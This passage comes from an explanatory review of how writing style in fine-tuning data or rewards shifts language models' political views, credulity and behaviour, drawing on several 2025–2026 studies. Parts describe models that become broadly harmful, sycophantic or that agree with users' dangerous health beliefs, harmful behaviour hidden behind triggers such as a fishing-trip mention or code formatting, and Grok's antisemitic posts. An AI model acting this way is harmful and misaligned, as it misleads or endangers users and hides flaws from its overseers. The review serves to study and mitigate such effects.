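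where μ sets the strength of the penalty.

As long as formal requests get more left-leaning answers, this term discourages left-leaning answers to the formal version and encourages them for the informal one. Both corrections shrink as the gap closes, so the KL penalty always preserves a little of the link. Suppose the shares of left-leaning answers start at 70% for the formal version and 45% for the informal one, and the KL penalty applies once to each version. With μ = λ, the best model has shares of 64% and 51%, an odds ratio of 1.70. With μ = 10λ, the shares are 59% and 57%, an odds ratio of 1.10. The model still leans left overall because the objective rewards equal shares, not shares near 50%.

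With eight answers to each version and true shares of 50%, chance alone produces an average squared gap of 0.0625, the same as a real gap of 25 points would. This noise is smaller when the model always takes the same side, so training to reduce the raw squared gap would also reward one-sidedness. The developer can avoid this by subtracting the expected noise. The model could also close the gap by declining to take any position, so the developer has to compare refusals too.

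*What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) tested a related objective, stance-distribution matching, which penalizes departures from a mix of stances chosen by the developer. The best solution differs from that of ordinary reward training only in how often each stance appears. The relative probabilities of answers with the same stance are unchanged.

A single target for answers in mixed styles would therefore act like a flat penalty and leave the odds ratio unchanged. To weaken the link, the developer has to apply the target to each style separately. If formal and informal requests have the same target and the stance penalty has strength κ, the logarithm of the odds ratio is multiplied by λ/(λ + κ). An odds ratio of 2.85 becomes 1.69 with κ = λ and 1.11 with κ = 9λ.

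Dierking and colleagues tried the method on cultural values. In one run, they rewarded a small Llama model for favoring achievement and status, while setting a target mix for its views on hierarchy. The model's probability of favoring achievement and status rose from 43% to 97%, and the KL divergence between its views on hierarchy and the target fell from 0.58 to 0.24. A second run with other values reduced the divergence only from 1.12 to 0.67, partly because many questions involved both the rewarded value and the value with a target.

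They pooled all relevant questions and matched the target across the whole pool, so that they didn't have to sample many answers to each question. They acknowledge that a model could meet such a target while answering every question one-sidedly, as long as different questions favored different sides. Even with a separate target for each style, pooling would allow a model to reverse its positions on gun control and rent control when the style changes, as in the earlier example. Comparing the model's answers to the two versions of each question would catch this.

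### How a scorer's errors get into the model

Any objective of this kind trains the scorer's mistakes into the model. The judge in the earlier example mislabels a fifth of right-leaning formal answers and a fifth of left-leaning informal ones, so its labels show a link in a model that has none.

Suppose the developer trains that model until the judge counts half of the answers in each style as left-leaning. The true shares are then 37.5% for formal answers and 62.5% for informal ones. Training has changed the odds ratio from 1 to 0.36, which is a link in the opposite direction. A final test with the same judge would show no link.

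Dierking and colleagues prove guarantees that don't cover scoring errors, though they note that developers can swap in a better-validated scorer. A developer could also correct the judged shares with error rates from human labels, using the formula given earlier. But those rates may change as training changes the answers, so people would have to label new samples during training.

### What pressing harder costs

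A developer could train hard toward one side and accept whatever remains of the link. Dierking and colleagues measured how such training affects a model's ability to take the other side on request. They used 2,953 questions about everyday decisions, each with two reasonable answers that reflect opposing values, such as deferring to a team leader or defending one's own view. They trained separate models toward each side of six value dimensions and tested them on held-out questions. They counted a question as steerable if the model followed instructions to answer from either side.

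Llama 3.1 was steerable on 88% of questions before supervised fine-tuning and on 0.9% after three passes through the training data. The rate at which it recognized which answer matched a given viewpoint fell from 76% to 11%, so it seems to have failed mostly because it no longer recognized the matching answer, not because it refused to comply. Steerability fell much less when the model answered in its own words. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 7 means fully adopting the requested view, its average score for the side that training opposed fell from 6.28 to 5.12.

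Light training also had problems. In reinforcement learning with λ = 0.1, the models stayed on the base model's preferred side in four of the six dimensions, whichever side the reward favored. At most settings with λ of 0.02 or below, they took the rewarded side on more than 90% of questions. On multiple-choice questions, steerability fell faster when λ was smaller. In free-form answers, however, the models with the strongest KL penalties ended up among the least steerable, so a strong penalty doesn't reliably protect steerability.

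DPO gave a better trade-off in one case. With λ = 2, GPT-4.1 mini took the trained side almost every time by default but remained steerable on more than 80% of questions. With λ = 0.05, it was steerable on fewer than 25%.

A smaller experiment used political questions from Pew surveys on which most very liberal Democrats and most very conservative Republicans disagreed. Llama took the liberal side on 82% of them before training and was steerable on 46%. Training it toward one group or the other reduced the steerable share to 31% on average. A developer who used one-sided training to suppress a model's left lean could therefore make it worse at writing for either side on request.

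Further training can restore much of the lost steerability. Dierking and colleagues trained the one-sided models only to identify which answer matched a stated viewpoint. Steerability rose to 95% on the value questions and 66% on the political ones, while the models mostly kept their trained defaults. These figures come from one training run per setup. Some of the trained models also gave little probability to either permitted answer, which makes their multiple-choice results less certain.

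### A reward that changed register but not doctrine

Rewarding a style doesn't always change the views a model expresses. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) trained a small Gemma 4 model on 156 moral dilemmas from four classic novels. Each prompt assigned one of five ethical frameworks, such as utilitarianism or Kantian ethics. The model wrote eight answers to each prompt and compared them in pairs for the quality of their arguments. Its choices served as the reward.

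The model's prose became more prescriptive, using "must" and "should" more often and "because" less often. On a separate set of posts asking for personal advice, the share of indirect replies fell from 25.5% to 6.2%. These changes mostly went in the same direction under all five frameworks, and the model used less Kantian vocabulary even when answering Kantian prompts. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues conclude that the model learned a register rather than an ethical doctrine.

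This is weak evidence that a style reward will not change political views. The prompts assigned the frameworks, so the model's answers could vary little in doctrine during training, and by the covariance rule, a trait that hardly varies can hardly shift. A closer test would reward the same register on open political questions, without assigning the model a side.

The model did pick up one trait that the reward didn't favor. Its answers grew from 780 to 1,078 words, although a length penalty had removed the advantage of longer answers within each group. One likely reason is that the rewarded words tended to appear in longer answers, much as left-leaning positions can accompany formal prose. Training only the visible answers, and not the model's private reasoning, may also have contributed.

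## What examples in a chosen style teach besides the style

If supervised fine-tuning on examples with no political content changes a model's political answers, something else in the examples must cause the change. Style is an obvious candidate, and a few experiments have tested it fairly directly.

### A text on evolution in the style of Trump's tweets

The online post about Trump's tweets describes one such experiment. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini reworded 848 passages from an essay on evolution by the Victorian naturalist Alfred Russel Wallace to sound like Trump's tweets, then rated the political slant of each reworded passage. It rated almost all of them neutral, and more of the rest left-wing than right-wing.

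The author fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the reworded passages and gave it the Political Compass Test ten times. Its answers were significantly more authoritarian than before. A model trained on an even mix of reworded and original passages also became more authoritarian, but less so.

The ratings suggest that political content didn't cause the shift. However, GPT-4o-mini rated its own output, and a passage can convey contempt for opponents or admiration for strength without taking a political position. Answers to the Political Compass Test also change after almost any fine-tuning, so the most useful comparison is with a model trained on Wallace's original prose. Trump's tweets are also an extreme choice of style, because they are tied to one man whose politics the model has learned in detail, while a courteous house style is only loosely tied to a large group of people.

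Another possibility, raised by a commenter, is that GPT-4o-mini passed on something of its own along with the style. Language models can pick up traits from text that another model wrote, even when the text is just a list of numbers, which researchers call subliminal learning. The commenter asked whether the author had repeated the experiment with two models that don't affect each other this way, such as one of OpenAI's and one of Alibaba's Qwen models. If Qwen also became more authoritarian after training on GPT-4o-mini's passages, subliminal learning would be an unlikely cause.

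Another control would be to have GPT-4o-mini reword the essay in a bland style and train GPT-4.1 on the result. If GPT-4.1 became just as authoritarian, Trump's style could not be the reason. GPT-4o-mini's ordinary traits seem unlikely to cause authoritarian answers, since chat models usually score on the opposite side of the test. But GPT-4o-mini was imitating Trump when it wrote the passages and might have passed on traits of that imitation.

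### Economics answers that shifted unrelated opinions

For a larger set of experiments, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, prepared right-leaning, left-leaning and balanced answers to 200 economics questions. On the best tax base, for example, the right-leaning answer recommends taxing consumption, and the left-leaning one recommends taxing capital income and wealth. All the answers were in dry academic prose and discussed only economics.

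The researchers fine-tuned a copy of GPT-4.1 on each set and asked it questions on ten unrelated subjects, including criminal justice, medicine and cultural taste. The original GPT-4.1 rated the answers on a scale from 0 (right) to 1 (left). On average, scores fell by 0.20 after training on right-leaning answers and rose by 0.19 after training on left-leaning ones, and they shifted in the expected direction on every subject. Scores barely moved on 46 control questions about hobbies, games and practical skills, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing or tedious.

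When asked open questions such as "What do you think about immigrants?", the model trained on right-leaning economics gave answers that the judge considered extreme 28% of the time, while the original GPT-4.1 never did.

More ordinary training data had similar effects. Training on 62 answers about business and finance that leaned slightly left or right produced about three-quarters of the shift. Training on 50 answers in the voice of a human resources consultant concerned with diversity moved the model left about 90% as far as the left-leaning economics data did.

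These datasets all contain some political content, so they show that views can spread from one subject to another but not that style spreads them. To study style, Graham and colleagues rewrote the economics answers in ChatGPT's usual conversational tone, keeping their structure and content. The table gives the average shift in the judge's scores for each tone, along with results from a survey of 1,506 multiple-choice questions, where a higher number means the model's answers are closer to Democrats' than to Republicans'. The original GPT-4.1 scored 0.047 on the survey.

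| Training answers | Judge's score, academic tone | Judge's score, assistant tone | Survey, academic tone | Survey, assistant tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right-leaning | −0.20 | −0.13 | 0.008 | −0.002 |
| Left-leaning | +0.19 | +0.16 | 0.072 | 0.073 |
| Balanced | −0.05 | −0.02 | 0.034 | 0.046 |

According to the judge, the assistant tone weakened the shift, especially to the right. It also cut the share of extreme answers to the open questions from 28% to 2%. But on the survey, the right-leaning and left-leaning models moved about as far with either tone. Tone also made little difference when the models had to choose between a left-leaning and a right-leaning option. After right-leaning training, they chose the left-leaning option 23% of the time with the academic tone and 27% with the assistant tone. After left-leaning training, they chose it 84% of the time with the academic tone and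 83% with the assistant tone.

Tone may therefore affect how strongly a model expresses its views in prose more than which side it takes. The judge may also read academic prose as more slanted. The multiple-choice tests avoid that problem because they need no judge.

Training on the balanced answers is the closest these economics experiments come to testing the educated-writer conjecture. By both measures, the model ended up slightly further right when those answers were in academic prose than when they were in the assistant tone. The difference is small, but it doesn't fit the idea that educated prose in general moves a model left. It fits better with the idea that the assistant's usual tone is associated with left-leaning views, so training in a different tone moves the model away from them. Economics may also be a special case, since a model might associate academic writing in economics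 with more right-leaning views than academic writing in other fields.

Answers about music also shifted GPT-4.1's political views. Country fans' answers moved the model right, and answers favoring pop, indie and hip-hop moved it left. Answers in the voice of a classical music snob moved it right on relationships but left on the environment. Graham and colleagues suggest that a music professor of this sort doesn't correspond neatly to right-wing politics.

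### Previewing the effect with a few examples

Fine-tuning takes time and money, so a developer might want to know its side effects in advance. Graham and colleagues tried to preview them with few-shot prompting. They gave the original GPT-4.1 five training examples and told it to continue with the same style, perspective and values on all topics.

On new economics questions, giving the model examples produced most of the shift that fine-tuning did. On the ten unrelated subjects, five left-leaning examples produced about 70% of the shift from fine-tuning, but five right-leaning examples produced only about 5%. On criminal justice, the right-leaning examples moved the model slightly left, while fine-tuning on right-leaning answers moved it far to the right.

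Graham and colleagues conclude that few-shot prompting shows the direction of the effect but understates its size. The left-leaning results support this, but the right-leaning ones suggest that few-shot prompting can miss a large shift almost completely. A developer who sees no change with five examples in the prompt therefore cannot assume that fine-tuning is safe.

The researchers also tried telling the model that it was an economist who emphasizes market efficiency, instead of giving it examples. This changed the model's tone a lot, but its views on other subjects changed less coherently than with examples. A model can evidently adopt an academic register on request without taking on all the views of the person described.

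### Other models and mixed data

The effect was smaller in Google's Gemma 3, an open-weight model with 12 billion parameters. Training on right-leaning economics answers moved its average score by −0.04, and training on left-leaning ones moved it by +0.09. Balanced answers moved it by −0.06, further right than the right-leaning answers did, so the −0.04 isn't good evidence that the model learned right-wing views. The forced choices gave a clearer result. The share of left-leaning choices fell by 18 percentage points after right-leaning training and 6.5 points after balanced training, and rose by 7 points after left-leaning training.

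Graham and colleagues also tested whether adding general data would weaken the effect in GPT-4.1. They added 200 ordinary answers about programming, productivity and everyday tasks to the 200 economics answers. With this mix, the average left shift fell by about half, to 0.10, and remained significant on all ten subjects. The right shift fell to 0.02 and remained significant only on the environment and on science and technology. The researchers suggest that the right-leaning training lost more of its effect because it worked against GPT-4.1's existing left lean.

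The model still saw every economics answer as many times as before, so the general data must have counteracted what it learned from them. Adding this data weakened the side effect without removing it, as mixing original and Trump-style passages did.

### Accurate food-safety advice in a wellness voice

Graham and colleagues' cleanest test of style used a nonpolitical topic, food safety. They prepared three sets of answers to 100 questions. The first set was accurate and sounded scientific. The second was meant to keep the same content but used the voice of "a polished wellness publication". The third was pseudoscience with false claims. Because the first two sets are both accurate, any difference between the models trained on them should come from the rewriting.

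GPT-4.1 judged the models' answers on a scale from 0, for rigorously scientific, to 1, for credulous or typical of wellness culture. The table gives the original model's scores and the changes after training:

| Subject | Original GPT-4.1 | Accurate, scientific tone | Accurate, wellness tone | Pseudoscience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 0.10 | −0.06 | +0.49 | +0.88 |
| Alternative medicine | 0.12 | −0.06 | +0.48 | +0.88 |
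| General science | 0.06 | −0.04 | +0.21 | +0.90 |
| Weather | 0.10 | −0.05 | +0.42 | +0.87 |
| Architecture | 0.24 | −0.18 | +0.55 | +0.73 |
| Control questions | 0.34 | −0.27 | +0.27 | +0.59 |

On health, accurate advice written in a wellness voice moved the model more than half as far as false advice did. Taken at face value, this result means that tone alone can make a model much more credulous, even about distant subjects such as architecture and the weather.

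The judge seems to have scored a warm or personal tone as well as credulity. Scores on the 46 control questions, which cover hobbies, games and practical skills, barely moved on the political scale. On the credulity scale, they moved a great deal for both models trained on accurate answers, in opposite directions. The original GPT-4.1 also scored more than three times as high on the control questions as on health, even though questions about topics like jigsaw puzzles involve little science.

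If tone alone accounts for a rise of 0.27, then about 0.22 of the rise on health and 0.28 of the rise on architecture are left unexplained, and none of the rise on general science is. This is a rough estimate, because the same tone may affect the judge differently on different subjects.

Another sign of the problem is that the wellness model's score on food-safety questions held out from training rose by almost half a point, to 0.53. Either the model had started making credulous claims that its training examples didn't contain, or the judge was giving high scores to accurate answers in a wellness voice. Graham and colleagues could tell which by having the judge score the training answers.

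A different test measured how the models responded to users with dangerous beliefs or plans, such as skipping chemotherapy. The judge gave 1 to an answer that fully pushed back and 0 to one that fully agreed. The original GPT-4.1 averaged 0.74. Training on accurate answers raised the average to 0.82 when they were written in the scientific tone, but lowered it to 0.58 when they were written in the wellness tone. Training on pseudoscience lowered it to 0.10. When a user blamed a 5G tower for intrusive thoughts, the original model firmly corrected them. The wellness model sympathized and said it was understandable that the user wanted to take "decisive action".

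This is better evidence than the credulity scores, because the judge had to assess what the answer did for the user. Training on sales copy for dietary supplements, in which every claim had research support, lowered the score by a similar amount, to 0.59. Some training unrelated to wellness also lowered it, to 0.51 after the right-leaning business advice and 0.63 after conversational answers in praise of popular music. Weaker pushback may therefore be a side effect of several kinds of fine-tuning rather than specific to a wellness voice.

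The rewriting also changed the content of the answers. One scientific answer about bacterial growth explains that *Listeria* can multiply in a refrigerator and gives thresholds for moisture and acidity. The wellness version omits these details and adds a narrator who checks the refrigerator with a thermometer and composts anything perishable left out for more than two hours. Graham and colleagues say that the wellness answers frame food as clean or contaminated, and as pure or compromised. This framing is close to a view about food, even when every fact is correct.

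The food answers also allow a small test of politics, which gave no consistent sign that the wellness tone changed Gemma 3's political leaning. Training on the scientific version moved the model's average political score by −0.03, while the wellness version moved it by +0.01, a change that could be due to chance. The wellness version therefore left the model slightly further left on this score. In the forced choices, however, the model chose left-leaning answers slightly less often after the wellness version (34.7%) than after the scientific one (36.3%).

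### Sports teams, bird names and sarcasm

A model's political answers can also change in ways that match no recognizable ideology. In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, Terry (2026) trained two copies of a Qwen model on about 100 examples each, all asking for the model's favorite sports team. One copy learned to name teams from coastal states and the other teams from the American South. Terry expected the first to become more liberal and the second more conservative.

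The two copies gave similar political answers, which differed from the original model's. On a scale from 0 to 9, the original rated its support for the US immigration enforcement agency ICE at 5, while both copies often answered 0. Both also expressed more support for gun rights, a conservative position, and for abortion, a liberal one.

One possible cause is that the training taught the models to express opinions. The original model usually denied having opinions, but every training example contained one, stated without hesitation. The copies had also become less coherent. When asked why it had rated its support for gay marriage at 1, the Southern model sometimes defended the number, sometimes said it should have been 9, and sometimes called marriage equality a basic human right.

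The training answers were almost entirely team names, so the experiment reveals little about style. But it shows why a developer needs to do more than compare a model before and after training. If Terry had trained only the Southern copy, its support for gun rights might have looked like a Southern political identity, but the coastal copy showed that it wasn't. The right-leaning and left-leaning economics models moved in opposite directions, so they pass this test.

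Other small cues have had effects that make more sense. Terry reports that Betley and colleagues (2025) trained a model to give 19th-century names for birds, and it began to act as if it were living in the 19th century. For example, it said the United States has 38 states, which was true from 1876 to 1889. An old name and a modern one can refer to the same bird, so choosing between them is almost purely stylistic, much like choosing between "death tax" and "estate tax". But the choice also indicates when the writer lived, and the model's claims about other subjects changed to match that period.

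The evidence on sarcasm is less clear-cut. In an online discussion, researchers described training Llama and Qwen models on written descriptions of characters, including a humorous one and a sarcastic one, to study which characters protect a model against becoming broadly harmful. The worst answers from the sarcastic Llama were full of stock sneers and contempt. The worst from the sarcastic Qwen were often barely sarcastic but took objectionable positions, such as prescribing authoritarian gender roles. The humorous character was one of the most protective for Qwen.

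Another participant pointed out that sarcasm ranges from dry irony to open malice. Sarcastic examples may therefore teach contempt along with the tone. The researchers proposed a character that uses irony but is explicitly not contemptuous. If that character still produced authoritarian answers, the tone itself would be a more likely cause.

### Fine-tuning as a guess about the author

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) of Anthropic build on the older idea of personas to offer an explanation that fits many of these results. On their account, fine-tuning selects and refines one persona from pretraining, the assistant. On this view, training on an example makes the assistant more like the sort of character who would give that answer to that prompt, so a developer can try to predict what the example will teach by asking what that character is like.

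In its strictest form, this account treats fine-tuning as an update of the model's guess about the author, like the one in the library notice example. Suppose that 5% of the authors a model might be imitating are of a certain type, and that a style is 30 times likelier from them than from anyone else. After one text in that style, their share should be

(0.05 × 30) / (0.05 × 30 + 0.95 × 1) = 1.5 / 2.45 = 61%.

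If 80% of these authors and 40% of the others favor some policy, the chance that the model's output favors it rises from 42% to 64%. This can happen even if the training text never mentions the policy. The update doesn't change the association between style and policy, and neither does rewarding a style under a KL penalty.

The account makes several predictions:

- Text without political content can shift a model's politics if its style is much commoner on one side, as in the Trump experiment.
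- A tiny cue can have a large effect if only an unusual author would give it, as with the bird names.
- Examples in the assistant's own tone should have less effect, because they need no new author to explain them. The judge's scores for the economics answers fit this, but the multiple-choice results mostly don't.
- A style should reveal less about the author if the prompt asks for it, which is the reasoning behind a technique called inoculation prompting.

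Marks and colleagues cite an experiment in which training GPT-4o on harmful examples strengthened an internal feature that also responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. Turning the feature up made the model behave worse, and turning it down made it behave better. This suggests that the training drew on a type of character the model had already learned in pretraining.

### What the persona account leaves unexplained

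The strict version predicts the wrong size of effect. In the calculation above, a second independent text in the same style would raise the authors' share from 61% to 98%. After a handful of Trump-style passages, the model should therefore be almost certain, and the other 800 or so should add almost nothing. Five examples in a prompt should also have nearly as much effect as fine-tuning on 200. That was roughly true of the left-leaning economics answers but not of the right-leaning ones.

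Marks and colleagues think the strict version is probably too strong. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user flips a coin to choose between a probability puzzle and a request for help poisoning a city's water. When the model had to continue the user's message, it gave a probability of 88% to the side that led to the puzzle and 1% to the other side. The base model usually gave each side about 50% in tests like this. Fine-tuning had therefore affected how the model continued the user's text, not only the assistant's.

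The account also doesn't predict which author a model will infer. Accurate food advice in a wellness voice could come from a careful magazine editor or from someone who distrusts doctors, and the account could explain either inference afterward. Terry's sports models are harder to explain this way. One possibility is that the examples don't suggest any plausible author, since no real fan has 98 favorite teams.

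Where the training happens inside the model can matter too. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, trained five models to give unsafe or flattering answers on one subject, such as medicine, and measured how often they did so on others, such as home repairs. For a given pair of subjects, the rates roughly followed a line,

Φ⁻¹(rate on the new subject) = α + β × Φ⁻¹(rate on the trained subject),

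where Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into a position on a bell curve. A smaller slope β means that the behavior spreads less as the model learns it. Much the same line fit models of different sizes from different companies. Changing the learning rate or the length of training mostly moved a model along the line, so these settings limited the spread only by limiting what the model learned in the first place.

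The slope sometimes depended on which layers, the successive stages of a model's computation, the researchers trained. When unsafe behavior spread from medicine to home repairs, the slope was 0.63 if they trained only the first three layers and 0.37 if they trained only the last three. For flattery, the choice of layers made no clear difference. The persona account doesn't explain why the two traits differ. Mukherjee and colleagues did not study writing style or politics, so it is unknown whether training only the last layers would teach a model a house style without changing its views.

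How far a behavior spreads also depends on the character the model is playing during training. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) describes training a model under prompts that assign it a character, such as a playful mentor. When the researchers first trained the model to give its default responses under such a prompt, what it learned next spread more widely beyond that prompt in all nine conditions they tested. This suggests a risk in teaching a house style through the model's default character, since any views that came with the style might then appear everywhere.

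The online essay *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* accepts the account as roughly true of current models but calls it incomplete. It argues that some of what a model does in long chains of reasoning, such as generating several answers and choosing the best, has little to do with imitating a character. Heavy reinforcement learning could also push a model beyond anything an author in its training text has done, and guesses about human authors would then be a poor guide to its behavior. This objection matters less for a model fine-tuned on a few hundred examples of polite prose than for one trained at length with reinforcement learning.

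### When instructions about tone preceded extremist posts

A developer can also set a style through standing instructions, without any training. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports that on July 8, 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok posted antisemitic replies on X, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". According to iHeart's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025), xAI attributed this to an update that was active for 16 hours and independent of the underlying language model.

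xAI said that it had tested Grok's instructions to find the ones responsible. In its statement, which Willison (2025) reproduces, it blames three. One told Grok to speak bluntly and not to fear offending "people who are politically correct". Another told it to understand the "tone, context and language of the post" and reflect them in its response. The third told it to reply like a human and keep the exchange engaging. According to xAI, these instructions led Grok to set aside its core values in some cases and to reinforce whatever leanings users had already shown in a thread, including hate speech.

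At least two of the three instructions are largely about style, and none was to endorse extremism. But the incident is weak evidence that adopting a tone is enough to make a model express the views associated with it. Grok was replying to threads that sometimes already contained extremist posts, so it could have copied their claims along with their tone. xAI had also given it an instruction about content a few days earlier, over the July 4 weekend, when, as Czopek (2025) reports in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, the company told Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". To isolate the effect of tone, xAI would have to run Grok with only the style instructions, first on the same threads and then on equally rude threads with no political content.

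## Changing the examples, the prompts or the pretraining data

When fine-tuning on examples in a chosen style also gives a model unwanted views, a developer can dilute the examples with other data, balance them, change the prompts paired with them, or penalize the changes they cause on other subjects. A developer who controls pretraining can also change the pretraining data.

### Mixing in general data

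Dilution makes sense if the side effects come from something that all the examples share. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found evidence of this in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. They compared models' activations, the numbers a network computes internally as it reads, before and after fine-tuning on a narrow subject. The average difference reflected that subject even on the first few words of random web pages. When they added a multiple of this difference to the activations of a model trained on false facts about baking, the model answered a request for a joke with text about cake.

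Their explanation is that the model can predict the training examples slightly better by always representing the subject they share. Undoing this change made three models worse at predicting their fine-tuning text and two of them better at predicting ordinary web text.

Minder and colleagues then mixed web text into 40,000 training documents containing false facts. Adding just one web page for every ten documents made the traces much weaker. In a small Llama model, the traces fell to the level of an untrained model, but the model also learned the false facts less well. This loss was smaller in the other two models. One set of false facts concerned abortion in Kansas, but the experiment measured whether the models treated the false facts as true, not their political views. In the closest political test, by Graham and colleagues, general data halved the left shift from economics answers and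 removed most of the right shift.

A house style is harder to dilute than a subject, because the developer wants the model to use it everywhere. Adding general data in other styles would teach the model to write in those styles too. If the developer rewrote that data in the house style, all the examples would still share the style.

Dilution can also hide a trait instead of removing it. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model never gave a harmful answer to ordinary questions. When a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were harmful, including some unrelated to food. The same happened with programming examples containing hidden security flaws, which can make a model trained on them broadly harmful. When these made up 20% of the training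 data, GPT-4o gave harmful answers less than 0.4% of the time in a standard test but 22.3% when asked to format its answers like code. Training on 10,000 benign examples afterward left a much smaller gap. Answers in the code format were harmful 0.41% of the time, about ten times the rate without that format.

These experiments did not cover politics, but a similar result there would be easy to miss. Suppose mixing brings a model's share of left-leaning answers back to 50% in ordinary prose, but the share stays at 65% in the house style. A test in ordinary prose would show no lean, even though the odds ratio between the two styles would be 1.86. Mixing would have turned a general lean into a link between style and stance, so the developer has to ask the political questions in prompts that resemble the training examples.

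### Counterbalanced examples

Another approach is to include political examples in which style and stance are unrelated. For one issue and two styles, the smallest such dataset has four answers:

| Style | For rent control | Against rent control |
|---|---|---|
| Formal | "Rent control merits support, as it protects tenants from sudden increases." | "Rent control is unwise, as it discourages new construction." |
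| Informal | "rent control's good, your landlord can't just double the rent on you" | "rent control's a bad idea, nobody builds anything once you have it" |

Supervised fine-tuning pulls the model's probabilities toward the frequencies in the examples. If 70 of 100 formal answers and 45 of 100 informal ones lean left, it pulls the model toward an odds ratio of 2.85 between formal style and left-leaning stance. If 50 of each lean left, the target ratio is 1. A dataset can specify the frequency of every combination of style and stance, which a reward that adds a style score to a stance score can't do.

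A developer who already has the unbalanced examples can weight them instead of writing new ones. To make each of the four groups count as 50 answers, the developer multiplies the penalty on each answer by 0.71 if it is formal and left-leaning, 1.67 if formal and right-leaning, 1.11 if informal and left-leaning, and 0.91 if informal and right-leaning. The groups have to be balanced on each issue, not just overall.

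The persona account suggests that writing both stances in the house style and leaving out the informal answers is not enough. In the library notice example, a style was three times as common among left-leaning authors as among right-leaning ones, and a policy had the support of 80% of left-leaning authors and 20% of right-leaning authors. If style and stance are independent within each group, a left-leaning author is 3 × 4 = 12 times as likely as a right-leaning one to write an answer in that style that favors the policy, and 3 × ¼ = 0.75 times as likely to write one that opposes it. Together, the two answers are 12 × 0.75 = 9 times as likely to come from left-leaning authors, although their stances are balanced. Adding both stances in a style that is three times as common on the right multiplies this ratio by 1/9, which cancels the evidence.

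To keep the house style as the default, the developer could pair the informal answers with requests for a casual tone. But a requested style reveals less about the author, so these answers might cancel less of the evidence.

The number of examples can grow quickly. Two styles, two stances and 30 issues require 120 answers, or 600 with five wordings of each. Covering every combination of the 20 style features counted earlier would take about 63 million. A sample of styles is more practical, as long as each answer is paired with one that has the same style and the opposite stance. A Plackett–Burman design can spread the 20 features over 24 mixtures, so that each feature appears in half of them and every pair of features occurs in all four combinations equally often. That takes 24 × 2 × 30 = 1,440 answers. Stance is then unrelated to every style in the dataset, but the developer still has to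 test whether this carries over to other styles and issues.

Examples that look balanced can still contain cues that nobody thought to vary. *Political Plasticity* (2026) describes a case in few-shot prompting where the questions were worded so that someone with a given ideology would answer all of them the same way, such as "Yes". A model could have copied the word without picking up the ideology, so the researchers wrote reversed versions of the questions and mixed the two at random. In longer answers, the cue could be that whoever wrote the dataset argued one side better. Even-handed content can also have a political effect, as when Graham and colleagues' balanced economics answers moved GPT-4.1 slightly to the right.

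Counterbalanced answers also teach a model to pick a side at random. If the developer wants an assistant that takes no side, the answers in each style need to lay out both positions.

A related method, which uses rewards instead of example answers, has passed a political test. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave models the same request about matched subjects from opposite sides of politics. GPT-5.5 criticized Christianity at length when asked, but when asked to criticize Islam, it declined to make a "blanket attack" and offered a hedged critique of particular laws and movements. Here the link between ideology and style runs in the other direction, because the politics of the subject affects the tone of the answer.

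Phan and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B by reinforcement learning on about 1,000 prompts. On half of them, they rewarded direct, substantial help. On the other half, the reward was highest for an answer midway between a left-leaning and a right-leaning sample answer, and zero for a useless one. They say that rewarding balance alone pushes a model toward hedging everything, while rewarding help alone pushes it toward arguing whatever the prompt suggests.

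| Model | Consistent tone | Consistent help |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B before training | 20.9% | 51.6% |
| Qwen3-14B after training | 61.5% | 95.1% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, the best of the other models | 47.4% | 87.6% |

Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did the grading during training and GPT-5.5 graded these results, so the improvement isn't limited to one grader's scores, though the two graders could share a bias. The pairs differed in political subject but not in the register of the request, so the trained model might still take different sides in formal and informal prose.

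### Asking for the unwanted trait during training

Inoculation prompting changes the prompts and keeps the example answers the same. The developer adds to every training prompt an instruction to show the unwanted trait, fine-tunes the model as usual, and removes the instruction afterward. Two groups developed the method at the same time.

*Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) tested this method on two traits that always occurred together in the training data. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on math answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. Without an added instruction, the model also answered unrelated questions in Spanish and in capitals. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", it later answered in English but still often used capitals. When they included an instruction to capitalize instead, it answered in Spanish and almost never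 used capitals.

Their explanation is that the instruction makes the trait less surprising, so training has less reason to change the model's general behavior. The persona account implies something similar. In the earlier example, one type of author was 30 times more likely to use a style, and a single text in that style raised that type's share from 5% to 61%. If the instruction made everyone likely to write that way, and the ratio fell to 1.5, the share would rise only to about 7%, and the chance of the model favoring the policy would be 43% instead of 64%.

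Suppose a developer wants to train on cooking and travel answers written in the warm, earnest voice of a progressive newsletter, without the newsletter's politics. The added instruction could be:

> You are a committed progressive. Whenever a political question comes up, you take the left-leaning side.

The instruction specifies the politics but not the voice. If it asked for a newsletter voice, the model might learn to use that voice only when asked, as the Spanish model learned to use Spanish only when asked.

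Results from the other group support naming the view. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) trained a small Gemma model on answers that praised users and confirmed their correct solutions to math problems. The model then tended to agree with wrong solutions too. Training prompts that asked for a praising tone made the model praise users less, but most of them didn't reduce its agreement with wrong solutions, and some increased it. The prompt "Behave as if the above solution is correct" did reduce this agreement, but changing "Behave" to "Respond" made it much less effective.

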